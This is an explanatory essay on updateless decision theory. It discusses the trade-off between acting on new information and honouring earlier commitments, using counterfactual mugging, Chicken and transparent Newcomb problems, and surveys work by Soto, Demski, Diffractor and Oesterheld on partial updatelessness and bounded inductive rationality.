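An agent that fixes its whole policy before it has thought much can commit itself to a crash in a game of Chicken. If it instead always acts on its latest beliefs, it misses the prizes that Omega gives in counterfactual mugging to agents that would have paid if asked. A partly updateless agent falls between these two, acting on some of what it learns and keeping its earlier beliefs about the rest.

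### When learning costs an agent money

In ordinary decisions, free information never makes an agent worse off on average, as I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose the payoff f(x, y) depends only on a fact x and the agent's act y. Writing E for the average over the possible values of x,

E[max over y of f(x, y)] ≥ max over y of E[f(x, y)].

The left side is what the agent gets by choosing after it learns x, and the right side is what it gets by choosing before. The left side is never smaller, because an agent that knows x can still pick the act it would have picked without knowing it. That is why it was better to compute the digit of pi before taking the bookmaker's bet on it.

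*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the assumptions Good's theorem needs, including that the agent's act has no bearing on which state of the world is actual. Counterfactual mugging breaks the theorem in a way similar to violating this assumption. When the digit is odd, the payoff depends on what the agent would have done had the digit been even, so it is not a function of the actual digit and act alone.

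*Doubts about Updatelessness* showed, using a helper bit, that part of the theorem still holds for agents that choose policies. The helper bit matches the main bit 75% of the time, and looking at it raises the agent's expected payoff as long as Omega keeps it the same when imagining the main bit coming out differently. But if Omega draws a new helper bit to go with the imagined main bit, an agent that pays only when the helper bit is 1 averages 0.5 × 0.25 × $2 − 0.5 × 0.25 × $1 = $0.125, and it would do better to pay without looking.

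Soto argues that every fact an agent could learn presents the same trade-off. Knowing it helps the agent respond to the world, but letting acts depend on it can break the cooperation between versions of the agent that would have found different answers. Suppose an agent can't yet foresee how it will use some digit, so it needs one rule for every use. With probability w the next use is a bookmaker's bet, where acting on the digit is worth $100, and otherwise it is a mugging, where acting on the digit costs $450 on average. Acting on the digit is better when 100w > 450(1 − w), which means w is above 9/11, or about 0.82. An agent that starts with w at 0.9 will therefore use the digit, and one that starts at 0.7 will ignore it.

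### Why not learn everything and then choose

An agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. Once it knows that Omega's digit is even, it can see that using this fact saves $100, so it refuses to pay. To prevent this, the agent must ignore the digit when deciding whether to use it, and it can do that only by following a rule that it or its designer adopted for reasons that don't depend on the digit.

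Rules for which logical facts to update on can't all be ranked from updateful to updateless. With two facts, such as a digit and a rival's move, an agent can act on both, neither, only the digit or only the move, and neither of the last two is more updateless than the other. With ten facts there are 1,024 combinations, and there are more possible rules if the agent can use a fact in some situations and ignore it in others.

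Soto and Demski worked on this problem in 2023 and produced a technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. *Martín Soto CV* lists Alex Appel as a third author. Many decision theories take as given how the agent's computations affect other agents, as seen at a single moment. Soto and Demski instead built logical inductors into their framework, so that the agent's beliefs about these effects change as it reasons.

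One of their formal requirements was a tiling result. In Soto's terms, a decision theory is dynamically stable if it always acts the same way as a version of itself that can bind its future choices. An updateful agent fails this test in counterfactual mugging. They also had ideas for combining the benefits of learning and commitment, but Soto reports that the work made the trade-off look more fundamental, and what to update on remained a free parameter. This does not prove that no good general rule exists, but the failure of "learn everything, then choose" gives some reason to expect that none does.

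### Acting on computations but not on observations

One reader of Soto's work proposed that an agent should update on everything it computes and stay updateless about what it observes. Thinking would then never put the agent at a disadvantage by its own standards, so it would have no reason to rush into commitments before thinking, and commitment races would end reasonably. The agent would still pay Omega when the offer depended on a coin toss, but not when it depended on a digit of pi the agent had computed. The reader doubted that offers of the second kind are common. An agent that expected one could commit in some other way, such as by building a second agent that pays.

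Soto replied that the agent would have to choose those other means before it had thought much, so they might be bad. Soto also thinks bargaining can have the same structure as a logical mugging. The reader answered that bargaining looked like a reason to avoid logical updatelessness, since being updateless there plausibly leads to terrible decisions.

Soto also questioned whether there is a sharp line between computations and observations. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" that we cannot cleanly separate truths that hold by meaning alone from those that depend on the world, because our beliefs form a connected web. Soto conceded that this may not matter in practice. The reader thought an agent could draw the line from its own workings, treating whatever arrives through its input channel as an observation and whatever it calculates internally as a computation.

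That definition is clear enough to program, but it can treat the same fact differently depending on how the agent learns it. If the agent reads in a printed table that Omega's digit is even, it has made an observation, so it pays, but if it then checks the table by computing the digit, it refuses. Likewise, it can ignore having seen a rival dare, but it can't ignore having run the rival's program and found that it dares.

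The most serious objection, which Soto also raises, is that other agents may not follow the same rule. In Chicken, a rival that commits to daring can exploit an agent that acts on what it has computed about the rival. The rule would work well for all agents if they all gave up the gains from logical commitments, but agents with different early beliefs may not all settle on it.

### Revising the prior after a new idea

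*Open-minded updatelessness* addresses a different weakness of early beliefs, which is that an agent may have failed to think of a possibility. The agent's prior then doesn't cover that possibility at all, which differs from giving it a low probability. When the possibility is later discovered, a closed-minded agent keeps to its plan, while an open-minded agent follows the policy it should have chosen at the start, judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had.

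In the post's version of Chicken, a driver, Alice, faces a predictor who foresees her policy and responds to it. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to dare whatever happens, since a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve. Then the predictor dares, and it first occurs to her that some predictors are crazy and dare against everyone. If she now thinks she should have given a crazy predictor prior probability p, a policy of daring averages −10p and a policy of swerving averages −1.

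| Alice's response to a daring predictor | Average if p = 1/20 | Average if p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

She should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10. When she revises, she changes the set of possibilities, their prior probabilities and the rest of her policy, which has to be consistent with what she has already done. She still judges policies from the same starting point, without conditioning on having seen the predictor dare. If p is 1/20, she still dares and crashes, although a normal predictor would have swerved against that policy.

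This would help the agent that gave no probability to Omega's stand-in choosing only even digits, and so kept paying a cheat forever. Suppose that after forty payments it first considers that the stand-in might be cheating, and decides it should have given that possibility a prior probability of 1/100. Under that prior, the best policy is to make at most nine payments in a row, so the agent stops at once. An agent facing a fair offerer wouldn't stop merely because it had computed the digit, since its prior already allowed for both parities.

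Other agents can exploit this by introducing new ideas on purpose. If p is 1/2, a normal predictor can dare in order to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve and get −1 instead of 0. The post defines an unexploitable version, which keeps the old policy whenever revising it would let others exploit her. That version gets 0 against a normal predictor but crashes into a crazy one, for an average of −5. The post favours the exploitable version, which seems right if Alice really endorses her new prior.

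An open-minded agent may also have reasons to become closed-minded. Open-mindedness could take more computation, lead the agent to beliefs it doesn't now endorse, or make its commitments less effective, because rivals may find a fixed policy easier to simulate. Soto therefore sees open-mindedness as a way of exploring which partial commitments look good from present knowledge, not as a way of removing the trade-off. A commenter replied that if the agent knows of a strong reason to stop being open-minded, the theory will recommend stopping, and if it knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that one exists.

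The proposal is incomplete for logical facts, as the post acknowledges, because it doesn't specify how to set logical priors or how to handle mathematical ideas the agent hadn't conceived of. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to more sentences each day, so we could count each newly included sentence as a new possibility. But the first probability it assigns to a sentence already reflects everything it has learned by then, and the agent needs the probability the sentence should have had at the start.

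### Acting on everything

According to Soto, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann would drop talk of counterfactuals and have agents update on everything. *Coherent Care* adds that Demski, from conversation, understands Herrmann to think that updateful and updateless theories answer different questions, the first about the best act in the agent's present situation and the second about the best policy.

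The essay illustrates this with transparent boxes. Suppose that Omega puts $1,000,000 in a large box if it predicts that the agent would leave a small box holding $1,000 even if the large one were empty. An agent that sees an empty large box gains $1,000 by taking the small one. But the best policy is to leave it, because an agent with that policy finds the large box full. On Herrmann's view, as Demski describes it, taking the small box and leaving it are both correct answers.

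Full updating also has practical advantages. An updateful agent never stakes everything on its first beliefs, and in Chicken it avoids crashing into a rival that has already committed to going straight. Soto compares such an agent to a gambler who limits each bet and so outlasts one who always maximises expected wealth, but adds that rivals may exploit the agent until it has little left.

An updateful agent also does not have to keep breaking its own plans. Philosophers call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its later choices and plans around them. Such an agent knows it will refuse to pay Omega after seeing the coin, so it never plans to pay. Another commenter objected that, if it could, the agent would still rewrite itself before the toss into one that pays.

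Demski's main objection is that an agent consists of many decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another. One test is whether some other way of deciding would be better from the point of view of every decision involved. Refusing to pay in a single logical mugging passes this test, because paying costs the agent $100 if the digit is even. But suppose Omega makes ten such offers at once, on ten different digits. An agent that always pays gains $1,000 for each odd digit and loses $100 for each even one, so if k digits are even it gets 10,000 − 1,100k dollars. An agent that has computed the digits refuses and gets $0 in every case, although paying would have been better in 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, all but the one where every digit is even.

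*Coherent Care* allows for an agent that refuses anyway. Such an agent may care only about what happens in the actual world, so that learning the digit is part of learning what it values. The agent should be fully updateful if every fact counts in this way, and fully updateless if its values are already settled. Demski hasn't worked out the details, but on this view the disagreement is about what an agent cares about, so calculating digits can't settle it.

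### When few facts are harmful to learn

A researcher who writes as Diffractor has tried to show that agents can learn to be updateless. An agent can plan for some observations, such as the result of a coin toss, but not for all the numbers it computes while making the plan, such as its estimates of how well each policy will do. Diffractor wants the agent to use such unplanned information without doing worse than if it had ignored it and committed in advance.

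Even the planning is hard. Ten yes-or-no observations produce 1,024 possible histories. If the agent has two possible acts and payoffs can depend in any way on the whole policy, describing the environment takes about 2^1,024 numbers, or roughly 10^308. Diffractor therefore assumes, roughly, that the agent needs to know only how changing its policy at one point affects what happens at each other point. About four million numbers are then enough.

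Under this and other strong assumptions, Diffractor derived a procedure called UDT1.01. In any situation, shifting the agent's behaviour slightly towards UDT1.01 does at least as well as an equal shift towards any other procedure. Diffractor worried about how strong the assumptions were, and found that plugging in a logical inductor didn't work. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* discusses which choices an agent should leave to its past self and which to its future self, and Diffractor is still somewhat confused about that.

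Soto also describes unpublished results by Diffractor about which updateless policies are not too hard to compute and earn good payoffs in the long run. The results rely on the assumption that few facts in the environment are harmful to learn. Soto compares such facts to the traps that learning theorists exclude, which are situations where a single exploratory action does permanent damage.

The assumption may well hold for most of an agent's thinking, since most mathematics has nothing to do with anyone's commitments. It is least plausible in bargaining, where almost any insight into a rival could be harmful. The damage can also be hard to see in long-run averages. If an agent loses $450 on each of ten decisions in a million, its average falls by less than half a cent, even though one of those ten could be the decision that mattered most.

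### Agents that test which advice pays

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the prior altogether. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and in each one it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

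1. In the long run, its estimates are not too high on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record, the total reward in those tests minus the total promised, must fall without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.4 and the value of a distant binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Such digits average 0.5, so a hypothesis that recommends the digit and predicts a reward of 0.49 underestimates the reward. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimate of its own reward has to rise to at least 0.49. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn that much, which requires choosing the digit nearly every time. If the certain reward is 0.6, the same reasoning shows that the agent takes it.

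Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winner receives the resulting reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but the sum each hypothesis receives over time grows without bound, so the agent never permanently ignores one.

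The order of the list matters, as it does for traders. The second hypothesis can bid 0.5 after four rounds, but the tenth needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds to do so if it hasn't won with a lower bid. The agent must eventually bet sensibly on distant digits, but it doesn't have to from the start.

The agent does learn from experience to leave the small box when a predictor foresees its choices. The hypothesis that leaving the box yields $1,000,000 proves correct, but the agent gets only $1,000 each time it tests the hypothesis that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000.

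Two such agents playing Chicken repeatedly can't keep crashing forever, because each must average at least the 1 it could guarantee by yielding. But they can settle close to any pattern that gives both an average of more than 1. For example, both could always yield, which gives them 3 each, or they could crash in nearly 15% of rounds and yield in the rest.

The theory handles logical muggings less well, because the agent aims only at the reward for its present decision. Suppose that Omega uses a new digit each round, and that the agent is asked for $100 in half the rounds and collects a $1,000 prize in the others. If it always paid, it would average $450 a round. But a hypothesis that recommends refusing and promises $0 would always be accurate, and so would one that promises $1,000 in the prize rounds. The agent's estimates would therefore have to average at least $500, which is $50 a round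 more than it earns, so it can't go on always paying. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in an agent that acts on an inductor's current prices, which also fails because the benefit of an act comes in a different round.

The result changes if the agent chooses between "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked" before it can work out the digit. Paying if asked then earns an average of $450, and the agent learns from experience to choose it. It can learn this only because someone arranged for it to choose a policy before it could compute the digit.
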